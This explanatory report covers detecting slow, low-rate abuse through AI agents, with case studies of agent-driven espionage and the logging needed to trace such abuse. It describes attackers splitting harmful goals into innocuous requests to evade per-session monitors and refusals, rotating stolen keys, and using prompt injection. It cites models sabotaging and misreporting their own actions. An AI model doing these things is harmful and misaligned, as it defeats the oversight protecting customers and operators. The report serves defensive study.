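# Detecting slow, low-rate abuse carried out through AI agents

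## What slow abuse through AI agents is and why single checks miss it

Slow, low-rate abuse through AI agents is harm done in amounts too small or too rare for any single action, session or day to stand out. A typical case is an agent that copies a few customer records a day for months. Work on detecting it draws on older research into long-running computer intrusions and employee wrongdoing, and on newer research about agents, mostly from 2025 and 2026.

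### Agents, sessions and monitors

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as reading files, running code or sending messages. The US standards agency NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The software runs the model in a loop. At each step, the model receives the conversation so far and produces either ordinary text or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a function and its arguments, such as "open customer record" and a customer number. The software intercepts the call, runs the function and adds the result to the text the model receives next (*Memorix*, 2026). *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that this message stream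 typically contains the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the model's intermediate reasoning, so a saved copy provides a good deal of evidence.

A session is one continuous run or conversation of an agent, after which the software clears the model's working context. *Memorix* mentions that copies of files the agent has read, generated code changes and tool outputs remain after a session, and agents often reread them in later ones. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) bases its account of misuse on the difference between an agent that starts afresh each session and an attacker who continues from one session to the next.

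An account is the identity a service assigns to a user or an agent, and a credential is the password, key or token that proves that identity. An entity is whatever defenders follow over time, whether a user, an account, an agent or a credential. A campaign is all the actions that serve one harmful goal, regardless of how many sessions or accounts they span.

A monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that scores agent activity for signs of harm. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by its view (which part of the record it receives), its cadence (when it gives a score) and its scoring rule. Their scores run from 1 to 10. The operator picks a threshold, and any score at or above it raises an alarm. Recall is the share of real campaigns that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases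 that it flags. A lower threshold raises both. Since an operator can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small part of harmless traffic, Pramod and colleagues fix the false positive rate first and then measure recall.

### Harm spread over time and harm split into parts

Low-rate abuse takes two forms. In the first, someone repeats a similar small act many times, and the harm comes from the total. For example, a customer-service agent is supposed to open customer records, and the only thing wrong is how many it opens unnecessarily.

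In the other form, the parts differ from each other and none is harmful alone. Pramod and colleagues define this as an attacker splitting a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together accomplish *h*, though no single *q*ᵢ does. In one of Isak and Dressman's cases, a phishing kit, copying a login page passes for a site migration and drafting a password-reset email is routine office work, but together they steal passwords. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 253 such tasks. It notes that a harmful instruction usually joins a neutral capability to particular values, such as a target. The benchmark's splitting step keeps the two apart, using six subtasks on average. *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, a 2025 workshop paper, named the phenomenon "sequentially contextual harm".

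Repeated abuse and split tasks need different detection methods. Repetition can be detected by counting, but a split task has no quantity to add up, so a person or system has to recognise that the pieces fit together. A patient attacker can use both forms of abuse at once.

Suppose a company runs 2,000 customer-service agents, each making 500 logged actions a day. Each agent opens about 200 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 20, so the count falls between 180 and 220 on roughly two days in three. One agent opens and copies 10 extra records a day for 120 days, or 1,200 in all. The fleet opens about 48 million records over the same period, so about one opening in 40,000 is part of the theft.

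### Three possible sources

The person misusing an agent may be one of its users, such as a member of staff who has permission to give it instructions. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for agents, points out that an agent can carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user. Every permission check then passes. Investigators can question the user, and the logs are good evidence of what happened because an ordinary user cannot edit them. The logs are much weaker evidence of why it happened because, as Isak and Dressman stress, a user can easily invent an innocent purpose for a request. Monitoring should therefore track the user across every session, agent and account that person can access.

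Alternatively, an outsider has taken over the agent or its credentials. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) treats the hijacking of other people's agents as a separate category from attackers running their own. One route is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email, and the model follows it as though the user had written it. Another is to steal the agent's key and use it directly. In both cases, the log records the action correctly but names the wrong person, who can act as a witness and identify the actions they never asked for. If a key was stolen, the database may also show reads that have no matching tool call in the agent's own log. Defenders track the credential and, for prompt injection, also the document or message that carried the instruction.

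The agent may also have done the copying without anyone asking for it. NIST lists a separate risk from uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives or exploit loopholes in their task. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from research settings, including sabotage, covert access to restricted tools and false accounts of the model's own actions, but cautions that behaviour in adversarial tests may not recur in deployment. In such a case there is no human culprit to interview, though the people who configured the agent can explain what they intended. An investigator can also question the agent, but its answers, notes and stated reasoning are all outputs of the model under suspicion. Only records made by systems that the agent cannot alter deserve much trust. The thing to track is the model version together with its configuration,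 because every copy may have the same fault.

At the start of an investigation, the company does not know which of the three cases it is facing, because the ten extra reads look identical in each. The log therefore has to tie each action to several entities at once. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks that organisations be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorisation. Many organisations could not do this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this fails: several people share one service account, or an agent serves many people and the log omits who requested which task, or the identity system does not link agents to responsible owners.

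Abuse is harder to trace when it crosses company lines. The affected service has records of the actions and the source accounts, while the model's vendor has the logs that lead to a customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) finds no efficient way to match the two. It cites the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face contained the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed anomalies in the evaluation the agents had come from.

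### Why a lower alarm threshold does not help

A monitor can score an action only on the information it receives. In the example, each stolen record is read with the same function, credential and form of argument as the legitimate reads around it. A monitor that receives one action at a time has no basis for scoring the stolen reads higher, so any threshold low enough to catch them also flags the fleet's 400,000 ordinary reads a day. Scoring whole sessions helps little. If each session is a conversation with one customer, the ten stolen records can be spread across ten sessions, and a single unneeded record in a session looks like a mistyped customer number.

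Even an accurate monitor can miss abuse spread across many contexts if it checks each one separately. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) used a standard monitor that caught essentially every attack confined to one context, but they call such monitors "structurally blind" to misuse that is visible only in aggregate. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code, its coding agent, by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Isak and Dressman tested nine models and found that splitting a task across sessions also weakened the models' own refusals on average.

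Suppose the company gives up on single actions and counts the records each agent opens per day. The copying agent now averages 210 instead of 200, a shift of half a standard deviation. If the counts follow a normal distribution and the days are independent, three possible alarm levels give these results:

| Alarm above (records a day) | False alarms a day, whole fleet | Daily chance of flagging the copying agent | False alarms in 120 days | Correct alarms in 120 days |
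|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 2.7 | 0.6% | about 320 | 0.7 |
| 240 | 45 | 6.7% | about 5,500 | 8 |
| 220 | 317 | 31% | about 38,000 | 37 |

Lowering the alarm threshold from 260 to 220 multiplies correct alarms by 50 and false ones by almost 120. Reviewers have more alarms to check, and only about one in 1,000 is correct, compared with about one in 440 at the higher threshold. Results would probably be worse on real traffic, because weekday patterns and sales seasons push many agents over the threshold at the same time.

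The bottom row contains a usable signal. An innocent agent exceeds 220 on about 19 of the 120 days, and the copying agent does so on about 37. But no single alarm shows this difference, so a reviewer who judges each alarm separately will close all 37.

### Patient intruders and dishonest employees

Security teams faced this problem long before there were AI agents. An advanced persistent threat is a skilled intruder who stays inside a network for a long time while avoiding notice. According to NIST's glossary entry *advanced persistent threat*, such an adversary also pursues its objectives repeatedly and adapts to the defender's efforts. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the 2025 investigations of Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before discovery, was 14 days across all cases. It was 122 days for espionage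 and for North Korean IT workers, so the 120 days in the example are not unusual. Intruders using the BRICKSTORM malware stayed for nearly 400 days, when a standard period for keeping logs was 90 days.

An insider threat is harm done by someone who uses access they were legitimately given. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes unintentional harm and insiders who work with outside criminals. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) provides the closest human parallel to the copying agent. It used Secret Service files to examine 80 fraud cases, mostly from US finance. Victims took almost 32 months on average to detect the fraud. The longer schemes took less per month but did more damage in total, about $479,000 on average against $383,000 for the shorter ones. The study suggests that small amounts drew less attention and stayed below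 approval limits. Among non-managers, customer-service staff were the largest group. Software was known to have helped detect the fraud in only 6 percent of cases, while audits accounted for 41 percent. Nearly all the cases ended in convictions, so the study leaves out fraud that nobody noticed, and the true delays may well be longer.

A hijacked agent shares features of both, because it gives an intruder a lasting foothold and works with access that the organisation granted on purpose. Pistillo and colleagues call the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. This is a strong argument for covering agents in insider-risk programmes, because most of the existing rules refer to "a person". Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new AI material in CISA's September 2026 revision covers AI used to manipulate or deceive,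 but not AI's wider role in insider incidents. The claim is too strong for detection, though, because agents don't show several of the signs that give people away.

A clerk who copies records by hand has to work slowly, but an agent could take all 1,200 at once, so whoever directs the agent chooses the low rate and can change it at any time. Activity at three in the morning is a reason to look at an employee but means nothing for an agent that runs around the clock. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that human insiders depend on motivation and limited attention, while a compromised agent can persist for long periods under valid credentials. Cummings and colleagues recommend checking employees for unexplained financial gain, but this check doesn't carry over to agents, which have no debts or sudden wealth.

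Running many copies of an agent can make abuse easier or harder to detect. Two thousand agents with the same model and instructions make a far better comparison group than two thousand people, but a fault in the shared model can shift all of them together, so none stands out. An attacker with access to ten agents can also take one record a day through each. If those agents share a credential, the database log shows them as a single busy client.

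### The order of work

Defenders work in a fixed order because each step uses the results of earlier ones. First, the company has to keep an audit log, which records who or what took each action, when, and with what result, for longer than a campaign is likely to last. It can then compare each entity's behaviour with its baseline, or normal behaviour, over weeks instead of days. When a count drifts, investigators trace the cause through provenance, the record of what caused an action or where a piece of data came from. They then combine weak evidence across sessions and accounts, which is the only way to find a task split across them. On a schedule, people review the resulting cases and some that no alarm selected.

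Finally, the company tests the whole system by planting harmless imitations of slow campaigns in its own traffic. It measures recall, false positives and time to detection, which is the number of days or actions between the start of a campaign and its first correct flag. If a campaign took ten customers' records a day and was first flagged on day 60, 600 customers' records would have been taken by then.

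## Documented cases and how they came to light

Most public reports of misuse through AI agents come from the companies that sell the models, and Anthropic's are the most detailed. The campaigns they describe lasted from a few days to a few months, and nearly all moved faster than a person could. Evidence about slower abuse still comes mainly from studies of people, such as employees who stole from their employers and intruders who stayed inside networks.

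### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

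The group's software divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as testing a password or extracting data from a database, and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions, so no instance needed to receive the whole plan. The operators also told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

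Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, the model spent two to six hours copying and sorting a database, while the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. At its peak the campaign ran at several operations per second, which Anthropic took as proof that nobody was directing each step. Anthropic also noticed that the model received far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a reader.

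Anthropic says the "sustained nature of the attack" led to the group's detection. The company doesn't say which measurement triggered the detection or how long the group had been active by then. "Sustained" could mean that the activity went on for many days, but the company also uses the word for the request rate. The distinction matters for slow abuse, because a detector that reacts to several operations a second would miss ten extra customer records a day.

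After the first detection, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It found signs that the group had handed its access to other teams for longer operations after collecting the intelligence it wanted. If so, the slow part of the campaign continued inside the victims' networks, possibly without Claude, and Anthropic could not observe it because its investigation covered only activity on its own service.

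### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company rarely says how long a campaign lasted, and for the main cyber cases it does not explain what first drew its attention. An outside firm, Gambit Security, investigated another large campaign, which targeted nine Mexican government agencies.

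| Campaign | Stated length | Pace | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage | Not stated | Several operations a second at peak | Anthropic's own monitoring |
| GTG-20006, Russian espionage | Not stated | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not stated |
| GTG-50014, data theft and extortion | About three weeks on one stolen key | Some breaches complete within hours | Not stated |
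| GTG-50029, political hacking | One month | 42 targets, at least 14 entered | Not stated |
| Mexican government breach | About two months | 5,317 commands in 34 sessions | Researchers recovered files from the attacker's servers |

The group GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Other jobs ran on a schedule, renewing stolen access tokens and copying files from victims' cloud storage with no person involved. Anthropic considers its findings consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group.

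Scheduled jobs like these could run for months at a low rate, but nothing published shows that these did. The group took hundreds of gigabytes, partly by exporting whole mailboxes at once. The only activity with a stated length is several days of work on a drone's vision software. If the campaign fell within the period the company gives for its cyber cases, it lasted nine months at most and may have been much shorter.

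The stolen key belonged to a victim of GTG-50014, criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion group. The key remained useful to them for roughly three weeks, during which they used it to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards. To the model's provider, these requests appeared to come from the key's legitimate owner, who was probably in a better position to notice the misuse. The thefts themselves were fast. One attacker went from a single developer's token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

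GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and media, used only stolen keys during a campaign that lasted a month. The hacker's software rotated requests among the keys, which mixed the traffic with that of the legitimate owners, so each owner would have had only part of the campaign in its usage records. The problem is similar to the one in the customer-records example, where an attacker spreads the thefts over ten agents, although this hacker had 42 targets and was in a hurry.

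The Mexican case is the best measured. According to Check Point's *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026), one operator broke into the nine agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, and researchers learned of it only after recovering material from servers the attacker controlled. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* (2026) instead describes a small group and a campaign lasting two and a half months. The attackers used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to a wiki entry, *Gambit Security*, the firm counted 1,088 prompts that led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions.

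That works out at about one session every two days, with around 156 commands in each. A monitor that counted sessions per week would have had little to flag, even though activity within each session was heavy. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Anthropic investigated the breach and banned the accounts. It also describes a small Russian-speaking group that used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls in 55 countries in five weeks, or about 17 a day.

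### Ordinary-looking work

Some less dramatic cases in Anthropic's September report come closer to slow abuse. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, and the orders together formed a scheme to get around European export controls. Anthropic calls the requests "individually mundane". A Chinese state security bureau had the model write daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and in one of the linked cases the model complied across many sessions without any safeguard intervening. A group in Changsha ran 13 agents on a schedule to collect public documents, including American military contract notices, any one of which would be ordinary to download.

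An Iranian developer of malware and phishing pages used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations and broke projects into harmless-looking web-development requests. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic found its safeguards less consistent when the developer spread the work over later, smaller sessions. This agrees with Isak and Dressman's laboratory results, but Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so nobody can compare the size of the effect.

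None of these four cases has a stated duration. The pattern of work suggests that they lasted weeks or months, especially the case involving daily briefings, but this is a guess.

Anthropic gives more detail about how it found some of its cases outside cybercrime. A tip from a research group that tracks the Wagner mercenary company led Anthropic to an account producing Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A tip from OpenAI led it to a Kenyan account that wrote fake grassroots posts in batches of 50. About 70 fake news sites in one network drew attention when they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other.

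In another case, a classifier blocked one request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Investigators traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists from countries where Anthropic does not offer service. They opened and closed the investigation in May 2026, and the operator regained access within days.

These leads came from outsiders, from poor coordination or from a single request that was unacceptable on its own. A careful abuser could avoid the last two. Of the cases where the company describes the trigger, none was detected because small acts on one account added up.

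Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial, without waiting for an alarm, which is closer to what detecting slow abuse requires. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could also have served weapons programmes. The search worked because the company already had a list of institutions, which a firm looking for one dishonest user among thousands of similar ones would not have.

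### The study of 832 banned accounts

A larger sample could in principle correct for the oddities of individual cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the research organisation MITRE. This produced 13,873 observations. Four in five accounts involved misuse of Claude Code.

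Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding separate scores for the threat the person posed, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They didn't multiply the scores because the result would be zero if any one of them was zero, so an account used to build working malware would look harmless if it had no known victim. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, though better detection may account for part of the rise.

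Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk actors are "not always the loudest or the most prolific". The variety of an account's techniques was a poor guide to its risk, with a correlation of only 0.27. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The best single marker of high risk was lateral movement, using one compromised machine to reach others in the same network. Only 54 accounts did this with the model's help, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

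This gives some support for looking beyond noisy accounts, but "loud" here refers to the number and type of techniques, and the study gives no durations. GTG-1002 was quiet by this measure even though it sent several requests a second.

The study also treats each account as one actor. Elsewhere, Anthropic describes a man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. An analysis by account would count someone like him as up to 29 small offenders and would not show his campaign as a whole.

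The sample is also limited because Guru and colleagues kept only accounts with enough detail about malicious activity to match to the catalogue. An account that did nothing except open a few more customer records than necessary each day would have had little to match.

### Why published cases are mostly fast

The published cases have passed through several filters, each of which removes slow campaigns. The first is discovery. Suppose that 100 fast campaigns each last 30 days and have a 10 percent chance of discovery per day, while 100 slow campaigns each last 120 days and have a 0.1 percent chance per day. The provider would find about 96 of the fast campaigns and 11 of the slow ones, so about nine in ten known cases would be fast even though half of all campaigns were slow.

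A company then has to decide that a case is worth publishing. Anthropic says it selects the most notable and novel activity it has found, and that these cases are not typical misuse. Copying a few records a day is neither notable nor novel. Investigators also need enough evidence to explain what happened. If a campaign left few traces, the company may only ban the account and write an internal note. Networks of accounts that copy models are easier to document because they generate millions of exchanges.

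The companies also report on their own monitoring, and outsiders can't inspect the accounts to verify what it caught or how quickly. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) notes that independent researchers disputed the GTG-1002 disclosure because it contained no indicators of compromise, the network addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can search for in their own logs. In the Mexican case, by contrast, outsiders recovered a forensic record. Anthropic's September report includes indicators for many cases, so others can check that the attackers' infrastructure existed, but not when a campaign began or what triggered its discovery.

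A model provider has an interest in publishing successful investigations because they show that its safeguards work. Anthropic also admits to failures, including the split requests and the daily briefings, so its reports are not purely promotional, but they omit any failures it has not discovered.

The shortage of documented slow cases doesn't show whether slow abuse is rare or common. Records of human cases are more informative about how long such abuse could go on.

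### How long patient people go unnoticed

Cummings and colleagues report that insider fraud went undetected for an average of almost 32 months, based on the 47 insiders whose timelines were complete enough to use. The study also gives durations for 61 cases, including some committed by outsiders, which averaged about 25 months. The median was 6 months when the target was personal information and 19 months when it was something else. The averages are higher than the medians because a few schemes lasted very long. Theft of personal information is the closest match to an agent that copies customer records.

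In the slowest schemes, which lasted 32 months or longer, offenders stole between 18 and 756 times. Without the largest case, the average was 58 thefts, or fewer than two a month. An agent taking ten records a day acts far more often, and even that was nearly invisible in daily counts. Cummings and colleagues found no definitive correlation between a scheme's length and its total damage, so "low and slow" describes only a tendency among these cases.

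Job type made a large difference:

| Job | Average length (months) | Average damage per month |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | 41 | $11,627 |
| Technical | 26 | $4,041 |
| Analysis | 20 | $2,785 |
| Customer service | 10 | $18,350 |

The groups are small, with 14 people in customer service and three analysts. Cummings and colleagues suggest that employers could audit customer-service work more easily, whereas accountants were often the first and last check on the accounts. One accountant invented an employee on a client's payroll and collected the wages for six years. She was caught when her supervisor, who owned the client company, noticed missing cash while preparing to buy a house. An agent that keeps the only record of its own work is in a similar position.

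Chance and complaints play a large part in other cases too, including two at banks where the evidence existed well before anyone put it together. At one bank, a branch manager passed on the account details of 25 customers over three months. Investigators identified him from the log of who had opened each record, but they used the log only after customers reported fraud. At the other, a temporary employee stole 12 deposit bags over three months. All 12 customers complained, but the bank did not investigate until the twelfth complaint.

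Employees, none of whom worked in IT, spotted 54 percent of the frauds, and customers spotted 30 percent. These percentages are uncertain because 45 percent of the case files didn't record how the fraud came to light. The often-quoted figure of 41 percent for audits is therefore based on roughly 44 cases. Cummings and colleagues add that the figure for software may be low because software had stopped other frauds before they became criminal cases. Victims waited almost five months on average after discovering a fraud before going to the police.

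Outside intruders have less time, at least in the cases that investigators examine. Kutscher reports that the median dwell time rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. Mandiant (2026) links the rise to some intruders who settle in edge devices, such as the routers and remote-access gateways at the border of a network. These devices usually lack the monitoring software that runs on ordinary computers, which partly explains the long stays.

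The overall median combines two kinds of attacker. Criminal groups often want immediate impact, and a gang that encrypts a company's files ends its dwell time by revealing itself. Spies have reason to stay, and so do North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Their median of 122 days is more relevant to agent abuse, particularly for the IT workers, because their employers gave them their access.

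Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43 percent the year before, according to Kutscher. In the rest, the first evidence came from outside sources. All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet. Some recorded dwell times are probably also too short, because investigators can date an intrusion only as far back as the surviving evidence goes.

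## Recording agent actions so that they can be traced months later

An investigator who opens a case on day 120 can use only what the company decided to record on day 1. Nobody knows in advance which of the fleet's 48 million record openings will matter, so the company has to log all of them in the same detail.

Monitoring software often keeps only a sample of activity to save money. A 1 percent sample would retain about 12 of the 1,200 malicious reads. The same agent's legitimate reads would leave about 240 entries over the 120 days, give or take 15, so an extra 12 would fall within the normal variation.

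### What one record should contain

When one of the company's agents opens a customer record, a useful log entry could look like this:

```
{
  "action":      "a-88213",
  "parent":      "a-88209",
  "time":        "2026-03-04T10:02:14.310Z",
  "agent":       "support-agent-0417, version 2.4.1",
  "model":       "vendor-model-2026-02-10",
  "config_hash": "7c1e...09",
  "acting_for":  "user-1187",
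  "credential":  "key-5531",
  "session":     "s-20931",
  "tool":        "open_customer_record",
  "arguments":   {"customer": "C-104882"},
  "result":      "success, 1 record",
  "read":        ["customers/C-104882"],
  "written":     [],
  "approval":    "grant-2210",
  "recorded_by": "database-gateway"
}
```

| Missing field | Question the company can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Agent, version and model | Did the extra reads begin with a software update? |
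| Acting for | Who gave the agent this task? |
| Credential | Did someone use a stolen key from another program? |
| Session | Which customer was the agent serving at the time? |
| Parent action | Did a request, an email or another agent lead to this read? |
| Tool | Did the agent view one record or export a list? |
| Arguments | Whose record did it ask for? |
| Result | Did the read succeed, and how much data came back? |
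| Data read and written | Where did the copied data go? |
| Approval | Did a person permit exactly this action? |
| Time | Did the reads start before or after a given employee gained access? |

The record should identify the model as well as the agent, because a vendor can replace the model without renaming the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a proposed common format for the data that AI software sends to monitoring tools, has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that responded. The configuration value in the sample is a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents, so it changes whenever anyone edits the agent's instructions or list of tools. If many agents start reading more records on the day the hash changes, investigators should begin with whoever edited the configuration.

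The credential field should contain an identifier for the key, never the key itself, so that people who can read the log can't use the key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) gives the same advice. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

In the customer-records example, the session field matters most. Each session serves one customer, so the company can count how often an agent opens another customer's record. Without the session field, the ten stolen reads look the same as the other 200.

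The parent field connects an action to whatever led to it, even when one agent hands work to another. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a separate IETF draft, gives each parallel line of work its own session and requires the original session to record the new session's identifier. Without such a link, an agent could hand the copying to a helper agent, and its own log would show nothing unusual.

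Some proposed log formats leave out the arguments. The July version of Kasselman's draft, published by the IETF (2026), sets seven minimum items for an audit log, including the agent, the person it acts for, the tool, the requested action and the time. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the list omits arguments such as an email's recipient. With such a log, the company would know that an agent opened 210 records a day but not whose, so it couldn't tell which 1,200 customers to warn. It would also fail to notice ten agents working through different parts of the same customer list.

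Sharif's format stores only a hash of the arguments, to protect privacy. An investigator can check whether two actions had the same arguments but cannot read them. This protection is weak for customer numbers, because anyone with the customer list can hash every number and compare the results. A keyed hash, which requires a secret to compute, limits this attack to people who hold the secret.

The result field should also record refusals, since someone probing the limits of an agent's access will trigger them. Sharif recommends recording the authorisation decision before the action and the outcome afterwards, because an entry written only afterwards cannot prove that any check took place. Some actions will therefore have two entries. The draft also warns that an agent may control its own clock, so investigators should compare its times with those from the tools it called.

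The approval field in a record of an agent's action should point to a permission in a log that the agent doesn't write. Zhao describes an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved that recipient and attachment. The agent logged sending the email at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway logged its delivery a second later. The three logs agree, and three different systems wrote them. For another email, sent to a press address, the agent's log has only a confirmation in its own chat window, and the server has no matching permission. That confirmation shows only that the window registered a click under the user's account.

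In another case, the agent's entry lacks the reference number that connects the logs, and a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether a person approved the email. The surviving records contain no approval, but one may have been given.

### Agent identifiers and provenance

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines three ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. A service that receives a request with an identifier can see that it came from an agent, and which one. If the service and the company running the agent both record the identifier, they can match their logs later.

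Chan and colleagues also anticipate slow harm. They give the example of a hiring agent whose bias is apparent only across many companies over a long time, and argue that finding such effects may require long-term tracking. They do not call for immediate adoption, because the same records could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

If an agent's identifier is just text that its software writes into a request, a dishonest operator can omit it or copy another agent's. Tying the identifier to a cryptographic key makes copying much harder. Sharif's format records how well the identity has been established, from no verification to mutual authentication with continuous monitoring. Even a verified identity does not help if an attacker has stolen the key, so the log needs separate fields for the agent and the credential.

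Identifiers show who acted, but investigators also need to know how actions and data relate. PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), offers a vocabulary for this. Its three basic classes are entities, activities and agents. An entity is a piece of data, such as a customer record, rather than a user or account. An activity is a process, such as a database query, and an agent is the person or software responsible. Links between them record which data an activity used or produced and which other activities it drew on.

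*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended this vocabulary to AI agents. It links each tool run to the model calls that informed it, and each model call to its prompt, model settings and response. Suppose a hidden instruction in an email made an agent copy a customer record to a file. An investigator could follow the links from the file to the tool run, then to the model call, its prompt and the email. The links would show that the prompt contained the email, but not that the email caused the model to act.

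Souza and colleagues built their system on Flowcept, open-source software for recording scientific workflows. Programmers mark a tool with one line of code, and Flowcept records its inputs and outputs. They tried the system on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent using GPT-4o chooses the settings for each new layer. Each decision affects the next, so one early error can spread through thousands of layers, much as a small abuse can continue through thousands of actions. But the evaluation was preliminary, the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was unfinished, and the case involved honest error rather than deception. The software also recorded no details about the agent itself beyond its identifier and name, although the data model allows for more.

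*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that PROV covers most of the record-keeping but cannot directly express that a piece of evidence supports or contradicts a claim. In the example, PROV can record that an agent opened a customer's file during a conversation, but not whether the conversation gave the agent a reason to open it. Another IETF draft proposes linking the user's intent, the delegation of the task, the permission and the action in one set of records.

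NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations can apply identity standards to agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference programme, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

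Most of this work is unfinished:

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Established standard, not specific to AI |
| PROV-AGENT | Research model with open-source software |
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Marked "Development" |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by an IETF working group, which replaced it with its own draft in September 2026 |
| Sharif | Individual IETF draft of August 2026, expires in February 2027 |
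| NIST's identity project | Concept paper of February 2026, demonstration planned |

OpenTelemetry is probably the easiest starting point for a company that already uses its monitoring tools. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. The conventions require only the operation type and model provider in every agent record. They require fields such as the agent's identifier and the conversation only when applicable or available, and they leave message text off by default. A company could therefore follow the conventions and still be unable to trace a theft.

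### Making changes to the log detectable

An intruder or dishonest employee who can edit the log can remove the evidence. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. In Sharif's format, each record contains a hash of the complete record before it:

prev_hash(*N*) = SHA-256(record *N* − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any amount of data into a 32-byte hash, and in practice any change to the data changes the hash. If someone edits record 5,000, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 5,001. Correcting the stored hash changes record 5,001, so that record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 5,002, and so on to the end of the log.

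Someone with full control of the log can change a record and recompute all the later hashes, and the forged chain will pass the check. Deleting the newest records is easier, because no later record refers to them. *aiAuthZ* (2026) suggests copying the latest hash to outside storage that accepts additions but no changes. If the company does this every hour, an intruder can alter at most about an hour of entries, which averages roughly 42,000, without contradicting a saved hash.

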